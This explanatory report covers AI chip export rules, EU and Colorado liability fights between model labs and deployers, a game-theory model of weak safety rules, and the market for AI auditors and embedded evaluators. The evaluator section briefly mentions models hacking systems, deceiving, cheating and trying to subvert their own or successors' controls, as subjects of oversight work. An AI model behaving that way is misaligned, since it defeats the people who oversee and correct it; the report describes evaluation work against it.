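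Howell also argued that there was no chip shortage, quoting a White House official who said in July 2025 that there were more than enough chips. That argument was weaker. Customers had booked Nvidia's Blackwell chips about 12 months ahead in late 2024, according to the advocacy group's figures in Cointelegraph's *US Senate Passes GAIN Act Prioritizing Domestic AI and HPC Chip Sales*. Nvidia's opposition is also some evidence of a shortage, since without one the bill would have meant little more than paperwork and delay for the company.

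Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren, one of the sponsors, presented the bill as help for small businesses and start-ups that would otherwise wait behind China's tech giants for chips. But the bill gave officials no power to choose between American buyers, so Nvidia could have served its largest customers, such as Microsoft, before those smaller firms.

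David Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop the measure, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The House's defence bill had no equivalent. Shortly before the final text appeared, Briefly's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* reported that negotiators were not expected to include the measure, which never became law.

Part of the idea survived in the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China. Exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* explains that the total processing performance they export also can't exceed half of what they ship to American customers. The rule gives clouds some protection for their supply,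 but not the bill's right of first refusal.

### The diffusion rule and its country caps

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing rule that the Commerce Department never enforced, would have limited where clouds could build. It would have left chip exports to 18 close allies almost unrestricted, kept them closed to China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped them for most other countries. Each capped country could have received chips with a combined performance score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That is about 50,000 H100s, or about 13,000 of Nvidia's later GB300s. A country could have doubled its cap by making security commitments to Washington.

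Large American cloud companies that met strict security standards could become approved operators, whose chips didn't count towards a country's cap. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and at least three-quarters in the United States and allied countries together. They could put no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

The percentage limits favoured larger companies. Suppose that two approved clouds each wanted to run 40,000 chips in Malaysia. For a company with a million chips worldwide, that would be 4 per cent of its total, which the rule would have allowed. For a company with 200,000 chips, it would be 20 per cent, and the company could have kept the whole project only by building more at home until it had over 571,000 chips in total.

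Patel and colleagues expected the rule to benefit Microsoft, Amazon and Google overall, and called it "effectively regulatory capture" by the three. They calculated that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it close to the limit, while Oracle was already far over the limits.

Oracle attacked the draft rule before the government published it. Glueck (2025), an executive vice-president at Oracle, objected in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that approved operators would have to bring ordinary commercial data centres up to a standard designed for sensitive US government data. He wrote that Oracle had been through that process and that it was "not for the faint of heart". He also rejected officials' claim that the rule would protect American cloud companies from foreign competition, and said those companies wanted the government to get out of the way.

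Some of his figures look too high, such as his claim that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80 per cent. According to data from Patel and colleagues, most existing and planned AI computing is in the United States and allied countries, where the caps would not have applied.

Microsoft's criticism, in late February 2025, was narrower. It asked the Trump administration to remove the caps but keep the security standards for trusted data centres. It wrote that customers in the capped countries were worried about whether they could buy enough computing in future, and might turn to China. These requests fit Microsoft's commercial interests better than the original rule or no rule. Without the caps, it could have sold as much as it liked, while the standards would still have imposed a large fixed cost on smaller clouds. Microsoft also had a sound security argument,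 because a well-guarded data centre makes it harder to divert chips to China.

Microsoft's opposition weakens the charge that it had captured the rule, but the rule could still have helped it against competitors. A company can gain market share while losing customers, as Google did under the GDPR. Criticising the rule also carried little risk by then, because a new president who disliked his predecessor's regulations had taken office.

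### Who is renting the chips?

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could rent one. The Commerce Department had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

One response was to make cloud companies identify their customers. President Biden ordered reporting on foreign customers' use of American clouds in October 2023, according to Caixin Global's *US House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). Blank Rome's *Breaking down the Latest National Security Tech Regulations* describes the rule the Commerce Department then proposed, which would have given due diligence and reporting duties to American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The department had not finished the rule when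 President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The cost of identifying customers depends on how many a cloud has to check. If the rule covers only customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model, it adds little cost, because a cloud should already know who is paying it that much. If the rule covers every small account, the work grows with sales, and clouds will probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Some foreign buyers could also move to clouds that check customers less.

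Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to chips but leave it to decide which chips, customers and uses to cover. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, after an earlier version had stalled in the Senate. By mid-November, the Senate had not passed the new version. Caixin Global reports that the technology industry expects higher costs and possible privacy problems from stricter identity checks.

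Cloud companies should find the Cloud Security Act easier to accept. Two House members introduced it in June 2026 to let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of them, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies legal clarity. Because the bill would not require reports, a provider that preferred not to look closely at its customers could carry on as before.

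### The rule of November 2026

The Commerce Department issued a rule in November without waiting for Congress. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other embargoed countries, or their foreign subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Renting that many around the clock at $3 an hour each would cost about $20 million a year.

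The threshold applies to the combined total for all such customers, and linked data centres count as one. Ten Chinese companies renting 80 H100s each would together put a data centre over the threshold. A cloud company therefore has to find out who owns even its smaller customers, which partly restores the abandoned duty to identify customers. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue.

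In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the House committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited for years. A scandal had just drawn attention to one of them. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents computing in South-East Asia to Chinese customers, and American authorities are investigating whether it broke export controls.

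American clouds may still gain from the rule. Its licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries doesn't apply to companies headquartered in the United States if the exporter files certain reports, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An American cloud can therefore expand in Malaysia without that licence, while its Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. The exemption in the GAIN AI Act is similar but requires companies to keep half of their computing in the United States. The rule's exemption has a security rationale, since Washington can more easily investigate and punish an American company, but it also gives American clouds a commercial advantage.

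An American cloud would lose that advantage if its Malaysian data centre depended on Chinese customers, because it would then need a licence under the remote-access part of the rule.

### Why two clouds can disagree

The table compares the main rules from the viewpoint of an American cloud.

| Rule | Effect on chip supply | Effect on foreign sales | Position taken | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
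| GAIN AI Act | More chips during a shortage | Easier for trusted operators outside countries of concern | Microsoft and Amazon for; Google silent | Never became law |
| AI diffusion rule | Little change at home | Limited, but less so for approved clouds | Microsoft against the caps and for the security standards; Oracle against most of it | Withdrawn without ever being enforced |
| Remote Access Security Act | Little direct effect | Could require licences to serve Chinese customers | Industry expects higher costs | Passed by the House only |
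| November 2026 rule | Perhaps slightly more, if fewer chips go to data centres serving China | Fewer Chinese customers, but an advantage over local clouds in five countries | Public comments due by 19 January 2027 | In force |

A cloud's existing capacity can change how much it gains or loses from a rule. Suppose a cloud already has 40,000 chips in a country when a new rule makes it hard to import more. If the shortage raises the rent on each chip from $3 to $4 an hour and customers use the chips 80 per cent of the time, the cloud earns an extra $280 million a year without buying anything. A competitor that was about to open its first data centre there has no chips to rent out. The diffusion rule could have helped clouds in this way if they were within its percentage limits on where chips could be located, but Oracle's existing capacity was a disadvantage because of where it was.

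A cloud company that designs its own AI chips depends less on Nvidia, so priority access to Nvidia's chips should be worth less to it. Google has used its own AI chips for years, which might explain why it said nothing about the GAIN AI Act. But Amazon also designs chips and supported the bill, perhaps because many of its customers still want Nvidia's.

A cloud's own chips are less useful against limits on foreign sales. Export controls cover any chip that scores above their thresholds, whoever designed it, so Google could not have escaped the diffusion rule's caps by filling a data centre in Poland with its own chips. The GAIN AI Act did make one exception. A company would not have had to offer chips to American buyers before sending them to a country of concern if it had designed and made them exclusively for internal use. The text didn't define "internal use", so it was unclear whether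 the exception would have covered chips that a cloud rents to customers.

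## Model providers against the businesses that use their models

Many AI products involve at least two companies. A lab trains a general-purpose model, and another business uses it to screen job applicants, assess loans or answer patients' questions. Lawmakers who want these products to be safe have to decide which company must test them and which must pay when they cause harm, and each company would usually prefer that the other do both.

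Both sides have a good argument. A bank that buys access to a closed model can't inspect its parameters, and doesn't know how the lab trained it or where the lab's tests found weaknesses. The lab doesn't know whether the bank uses the model to decide on mortgages, which data the bank supplies or whether its staff check the answers. A lab with a million business customers also can't assess how each of them uses the model.

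### Lobbying over the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated systems by their use. Tools for hiring, lending or marking exams were "high-risk" and came with heavy duties, while general-purpose models had no rules of their own. Lawmakers then discussed counting general-purpose systems as high-risk too, since customers could put them to high-risk uses. Under that approach, a developer like OpenAI would have had those duties even if most of its customers only wanted help with emails.

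Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, used documents from the European Commission to show how OpenAI resisted having its general-purpose models treated as high-risk. Its staff met officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. OpenAI wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but granted that people could use the language model in high-risk ways. Like OpenAI, Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that set out to use AI for a high-risk purpose, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models.

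OpenAI also made narrower requests. It didn't want a system to count as high-risk because employers used it to draft job descriptions or teachers used it to draft exam questions. It wanted to update its systems for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk, and it included a new exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo.

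The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, but they don't show that its requests changed the law. Parliament also created a separate set of lighter duties, which OpenAI supported, for "foundation models", its term for powerful models trained on large amounts of data. Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation at the time, which was compatible with the lobbying if he wanted rules for the most powerful models but not for every model that a customer might misuse.

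Some European developers wanted even less regulation. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy proposed in a joint paper that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The three governments argued that the risks came from how people applied AI and not from the technology itself. Two start-ups, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had pressed for this approach. Mistral was less than a year old and had the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha was Germany's best-known model developer. The governments hoped to help such companies catch up with American ones, but the lighter treatment would also have applied to OpenAI's and Google's models.

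Many smaller software companies wanted the opposite. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, called for duties on foundation models because its members build products on them. If a model's developer didn't have to test it or provide documentation, a ten-person company selling a hiring tool would have to vouch for a model it couldn't inspect. Protecting small companies was therefore an argument for either position, depending on whether those companies made models or bought them.

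Negotiators agreed in December 2023 to put duties on both:

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A lab | Documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data; for the most capable models, also testing, security and incident reports |
| Provider of a high-risk system | A company that sells software for ranking job applicants | Risk management, data checks, technical documents and an assessment before sale |
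| Deployer of a high-risk system | An employer that uses the software | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, keep logs and tell workers about it |

The labs kept most of what they had asked for in 2022, because a general-purpose model becomes high-risk only when someone gives it a high-risk purpose. The company that does so takes on the heavy duties. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has never trained a model.

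Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted models to be governed only by codes of conduct, and they didn't get that. But the act's heaviest duties apply only to models above a high computing threshold, and open-weight models below it have fewer duties than other models. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because Mistral's supporters had presented it as Europe's alternative to the American giants. Mistral's position on the act had always been close to Microsoft's, though, because both companies sold models to other businesses.

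### Who gained from the delay

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.

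The largest direct gains went to companies that sell or use high-risk systems. The Commission had estimated the cost to providers at no more than €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification. Avoiding all of that for 16 months would save them about €270 million to €800 million. The real saving is probably smaller, because some companies had already paid for part of the work and the delay for AI in regulated products is only 12 months.

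Some of the gain may be permanent, because a system already on the market when the duties begin stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design. A vendor therefore has 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never need an assessment. Vendors that had prepared for August 2026 lost their head start over competitors, and job applicants and borrowers lost protections they would otherwise have had.

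Labs gained less, because the Omnibus left their main duties as providers of general-purpose models in place. They benefit indirectly if customers who feared the high-risk rules now buy more. The delay had a reasonable public justification, since the official technical standards were not ready and the Commission expected compliance to cost a third more without them.

### Colorado's dispute over liability

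EU negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026, the same month Colorado replaced its AI law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes both as part of a move from sprawling AI laws to narrower ones.

The original Colorado AI Act, passed in 2024, was meant to stop AI from discriminating in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care. Like the EU's act, it gave separate duties to developers and deployers. Developers had to document their systems and tell the state's attorney general about any discrimination they discovered. Deployers had to manage risks, assess the system's impact, notify consumers and let them challenge decisions. Each violation could bring a fine of up to $20,000, according to The Colorado Sun (2025).

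The law never took effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who wrote it, tried to amend it in the spring of 2025 but dropped the amending bill when the groups involved couldn't agree (McDermott Will & Emery, *What’s Next After Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law*, 2025). He tried again in a special session that August, with a bill that would have simplified the disclosures.

The second attempt collapsed over who would pay for discrimination. The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law* reports that on 24 August Rodriguez introduced an amendment for "joint and several liability", under which a victim can collect the full damages from any of the parties responsible. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $1 million and finds the employer 80 per cent at fault and the developer 20 per cent. If each pays only its own share, the developer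 owes $200,000. Under joint and several liability, the applicant could collect the whole $1 million from the developer, which would then have to recover $800,000 from the employer, and would lose that money if the employer had gone bankrupt.

The deal had failed by Monday. Rodriguez told the Senate that businesses, consumer advocates, unions and educators had come together but that "big tech" disliked the liability, according to The Colorado Sun. His co-sponsor, Brianna Titone, said tech companies had called liability a "non-starter". She took her name off the bill in protest when Rodriguez changed it to only delay the law until June 2026. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, said the proposed deal "fell short", Kiowa County Press reported.

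The Colorado Chamber of Commerce also opposed the amendment, so this wasn't simply a fight between developers and deployers. Its head, Loren Furman, told The Sum & Substance that the change would have meant "higher legal risks for all businesses". Opposing it makes sense for many deployers, because joint and several liability puts the most risk on whichever party has the most money, and that isn't always the developer. A large bank that bought hiring software from a start-up could have ended up paying for the start-up's mistakes, while a small shop using a Google product would have been in a much better position.

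The governor then set up a working group that included industry, consumer advocates, hospitals and schools. In March 2026 the group agreed unanimously on a framework that assigned liability to developers and deployers based on each one's role in the harm, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). xAI, a model developer, was already challenging the original law in court. The US Justice Department joined xAI's side on 24 April, and a judge suspended enforcement three days later, LawFuel reports. In May the legislature passed a replacement by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House.

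| | 2024 act | August 2025 amendment | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' duties | Reasonable care, documents, a public statement, reports of discrimination | Shorter disclosures | Documents and notices of important updates |
| Deployers' duties | Reasonable care, risk management, impact assessments, notices, a way to appeal | Explanations of decisions | Notices, explanations of adverse decisions, human review where commercially reasonable |
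| Who pays for discrimination | No special division | Either could owe the full amount | Fault divided according to each party's share |
| Outcome | Repealed before it took effect | Abandoned | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

xAI's lawsuit could still delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Developers and deployers both have less paperwork than under the 2024 act, but deployers still do most of the work that involves consumers. When a system contributes to a decision against someone, such as denying them a loan, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. Developers must give deployers the information needed to do this. The attorney general enforces these duties and must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

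Developers also got strong protection against claims about unexpected uses. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a developer is liable for discrimination only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. This helps labs more than it helps companies that make specialised tools. A vendor of hiring software would struggle to deny that it intended customers to use it for hiring, while a lab that sells a general-purpose model without marketing it for such decisions may not count as a developer under the act.

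Deployers fared very differently. Banks lost an exemption they had under the 2024 act, although a bank that already sends the credit notices required by federal law may not need to send another. Hospitals are exempt from most of the new act, but it still covers their employment decisions and gives them some duties when they assess patients for financial help. The Colorado Hospital Association supported the bill, while the Chamber wanted amendments but thought it struck a reasonable balance, according to The Gazette (2026).

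### How a weak rule can make products less safe

Companies' arguments about who should be responsible leave out how each would react to a rule on the other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this. It has two players, a provider that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for one use. The simplest version has these steps:

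1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the provider's model, the specialist's finished product or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, or stays out of the market.
4. The specialist decides how much safety to add, or stays out.
5. They sell the product and share the revenue.

Safety is a single number, and revenue rises with it because customers prefer safer products. The cost of each company's contribution rises with its square, so the first improvements are cheap and later ones are expensive. If the companies split the revenue equally and face the same costs, their payoffs in the simplest case are:

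**Provider's payoff = ½ × final safety − (provider's contribution)²**

**Specialist's payoff = ½ × final safety − (specialist's contribution)²**

Without any rule, each company contributes 0.25 to the product's safety. At that level, the last bit of safety costs the company as much as it brings in. The product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

If the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 but sets no minimum for the provider's model, the product becomes slightly less safe than it was without the rule. The provider knows that the specialist must reach 0.49 to sell anything, so it can contribute nothing, save its own costs and still collect half of the revenue. The specialist does all the work because a tiny profit is better than none, and it stops at 0.49 because going further would cost more than it earned.

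With these numbers, the provider prefers to contribute nothing if the required minimum is above 0.375, because half of that minimum is then more than the 0.1875 it earned before. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing. One just above 0.375 reduces safety by about a quarter, and one above 0.5 makes the product safer than it was without a rule.

The table adds two stricter rules, using the same formulas and an equal split of revenue:

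| Minimum safety required | Provider contributes | Specialist contributes | Final safety | Provider earns | Specialist earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the finished product | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the finished product | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model and 1 for the finished product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

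Regulating both companies doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit by a third. They could have chosen the same safety contributions without a rule, but neither could trust the other to keep its promise. If the provider contributed 0.5 voluntarily, the specialist would do best by adding only 0.25. The specialist would then earn about 0.31, while the provider's profit would fall to 0.125. The provider can predict this, so it contributes less to begin with. A rule on both makes the promises binding, which gives companies a commercial reason to ask for regulation even if it hurts no competitor.

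But the provider would earn even more if a strict rule applied only to the finished product, 0.41 compared with 0.25 under rules for both, and the product would be just as safe. The specialist would only break even. In this model, then, a provider that lobbies for duties on uses is a bootlegger, and its customers have good reason to want duties on models.

### How far to trust the model

The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the simple version of the game, some weak rule on the specialist backfires for any split that gives both companies a share of the revenue. In the paper's fuller version, the companies invest in the product's performance as well as its safety. In a later draft, they prove that backfiring still occurs there if both companies would have invested in both without a rule, given the same kind of costs. Backfiring can also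 happen with weak rules on both companies, but not with a rule on the provider alone.

The assumptions matter more than the algebra:

- There is one provider and, in the main results, one specialist. A real specialist could switch to another lab if its supplier cut back on safety, which would make cutting back less attractive.
- The specialist can add safety but can't remove it, although fine-tuning a model can weaken its safeguards.
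- One company's safety work can replace the other's. A hospital can add human checks, but it can't remove dangerous biological knowledge from a closed model.
- The regulator can measure safety, and the penalties are harsh enough that companies comply or leave.
- Customers pay more for safer products. If they didn't, neither company would invest in safety without a rule, so there would be nothing for a weak rule to reduce.

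Competition between labs probably makes backfiring less likely than it is in the theoretical model, at least for defects that customers can detect. Backfiring is more plausible for defects that customers notice late or can't trace to the AI model. A lab might leave testing for discrimination to vendors of hiring software, for example, if the law made only vendors responsible for it.

Neither Colorado's act nor the EU's fits the model exactly, because most of their duties cover documents and processes rather than a minimum level of safety. The EU's act is closer to the version with rules on both companies. But its high-risk duties have been postponed, so its rules for the most capable AI models apply without most of the matching duties on uses. In the model, that arrangement can't backfire, but it may leave the finished product less safe than rules on both companies would.

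### Contracts can move the cost

The company that a law holds responsible may not be the one that ends up paying. A contract can include an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other party's losses. It can also forbid certain uses or limit what the supplier owes, for example to the fees the customer paid in the past year.

Suppose a bank pays a vendor $200,000 a year for lending software. A court awards rejected borrowers $5 million and finds the vendor 40 per cent at fault, so the vendor owes $2 million and the bank $3 million. If the bank had agreed to indemnify the vendor, the bank would pay the full $5 million and the vendor would pay nothing, despite the court's finding of fault.

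Colorado's new act makes such clauses void when they cover a company's own part in unlawful discrimination. The vendor would have to pay its $2 million, but it could recover the money through its prices. If it has 100 similar customers and expects one such judgment a year, charging each an extra $20,000 would cover the cost. Each bank would then pay a predictable 10 per cent more instead of risking a $2 million bill. The vendor would also have a reason to test its software, since fewer judgments would let it charge less than its competitors. Goodwin expects the ban to encourage developers and deployers to do the kind of testing that the 2026 act no longer requires.

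The ban has an exception that makes usage terms valuable. A developer can still be indemnified for uses it didn't intend if it gave the deployer the required documents. A chatbot can be exempt from the act's duties altogether if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions about people and a usage policy forbids such decisions. If a manager ignores the policy and asks the chatbot to rank job applicants, the employer is responsible and the lab probably isn't. Writing the policy costs the lab almost nothing, and the act doesn't require it to check whether customers obey.

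The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have protected small companies from unfair terms imposed by their AI suppliers, but the final act left this out. A start-up that builds on a lab's model may therefore have to accept the lab's limits on liability while promising much more to its own customers.

Suppliers sometimes take on risk voluntarily to win business. In 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims over their AI products. A small lab could make the same promise, but a bank facing a $5 million claim would have less reason to believe it. A law that makes deployers liable could help the richest providers, because cautious customers would pay more for a supplier that could afford to cover their losses.

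## Auditors, evaluators and compliance vendors

A bank that can't inspect its supplier's model can pay an assurance firm to test it, and a government that doubts a lab's safety claims can require the lab to hire an assurance firm too. Such a requirement helps assurance firms more directly than safety laws help labs, because it makes companies buy what assurance firms sell.

In the formula for net gain, almost all of an assurance firm's benefit is therefore profit from new demand. Suppose a law makes each of ten developers buy a $5 million audit every year, and auditors keep 20 per cent of their fees as profit. The auditors would share $10 million a year, minus the cost of any licences they need. They would gain less if some developers were already buying audits voluntarily.

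### Who pays whom

Assurance firms differ most in where their money comes from:

| Kind of firm | Example | Who pays | What it gains from a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit evaluator | METR | Donors | Access and influence, but little profit |
| Commercial tester | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Clients and investors | Fees |
| Certifier | Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor | The company it assesses | Fees, and protection from rivals if the law requires accreditation |
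| Consulting or accounting firm | Accenture | The company it assesses, which may also buy or sell other services | Fees, and a closer relationship with a large client |
| Compliance software vendor | Makers of consent tools under the GDPR | Companies that must comply | Subscriptions |
| Insurer | The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up | Policyholders | Premiums, minus claims |

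Some organisations fit more than one row. Apollo Research, which began as a nonprofit project studying deceptive AI, also offers monitoring software called Watcher. If an evaluator like this finds that a lab monitors its models badly, it may have a product that would help.

Insurers have an unusual reason to be strict, because they lose money when they underestimate a danger. Suppose a $1 million test would cut the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. An insurer that covers the whole loss saves $2 million a year on average and should insist on the test. If the policy pays at most $20 million, the insurer saves only $400,000 and has no financial reason to pay for the test. Insurers usually cap what they pay, so they are better suited to checking for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes.

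### The White House accord

Much of the new American demand comes from a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), it describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

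1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

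The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim to convene the board committee by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

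A four-week deadline favours evaluators that can start at once, since a company in a hurry has little time to compare prices. But a company could keep its promise cheaply by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow task. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a model or what makes an assessor independent.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

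Anthropic and OpenAI had already hired outside evaluators by the December meeting. In September Anthropic promised to "embed" some evaluators, who would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, before the accord existed.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluations itself, although it said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

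In October Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. The available terms show how much these arrangements vary:

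| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| Access | Employee-like | Limited to the agreed subject | On-site, limited to the agreed subject |

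NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appears much more restrictive than Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed but praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily. He said OpenAI presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. If OpenAI is right, a company can satisfy the accord by giving assessors much less than employee-level access.

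Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a protection that places little burden on a lab. OpenAI agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what Apollo's staff couldn't examine.

METR has already used a similar right. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, which is a plausible reason but also a commercial one. METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's fees, so the problem came from Anthropic's control over what outsiders could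 see and repeat.

### What laws would add

Labs made these agreements voluntarily and could decline to renew them. A law would give assurance firms steadier demand, but which firms got the work would depend on the law.

| Source of demand | Can a covered company refuse? | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes | An external auditor or evaluator of the company's choice |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements | Yes, by not renewing them | Evaluators the lab has chosen |
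| Illinois SB 315 | No, from 2028 | Outside auditors |
| Massachusetts Senate bill | No, if it passes | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | No, if they pass | Private or nonprofit "independent verification organisations" |
| SAFE AI Act draft | No, if it passes | Largely government evaluators |

An independent verification organisation is a body outside both the lab and the government that checks whether a model or a company meets a standard. The July FRONTIER text requires these bodies to have a government licence for some assessments. Licensing could keep out incompetent evaluators. But if a shortage of licensed evaluators raised the price of an assessment from $5 million to $8 million, the extra $3 million would go to those that already had a licence.

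### How big is the market?

There is no good official figure for the market in frontier safety audits. The UK government's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) covers a much wider market, including tests for bias and help with governance. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, and that together they employed 12,572 people in that work and generated about £1.01 billion. The average was about 24 people and £1.9 million per firm. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance, so most also had other business.

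The European Commission estimated that verifying high-risk systems would cost around €100 million a year. Anthropic plans to invest an average of at least $200 million a year with Accenture, which expects to match it. This money is for building capacity, so it isn't directly comparable with audit fees. Still, one lab's voluntary commitment could bring more money into evaluation than the EU's verification rules for a whole class of products.

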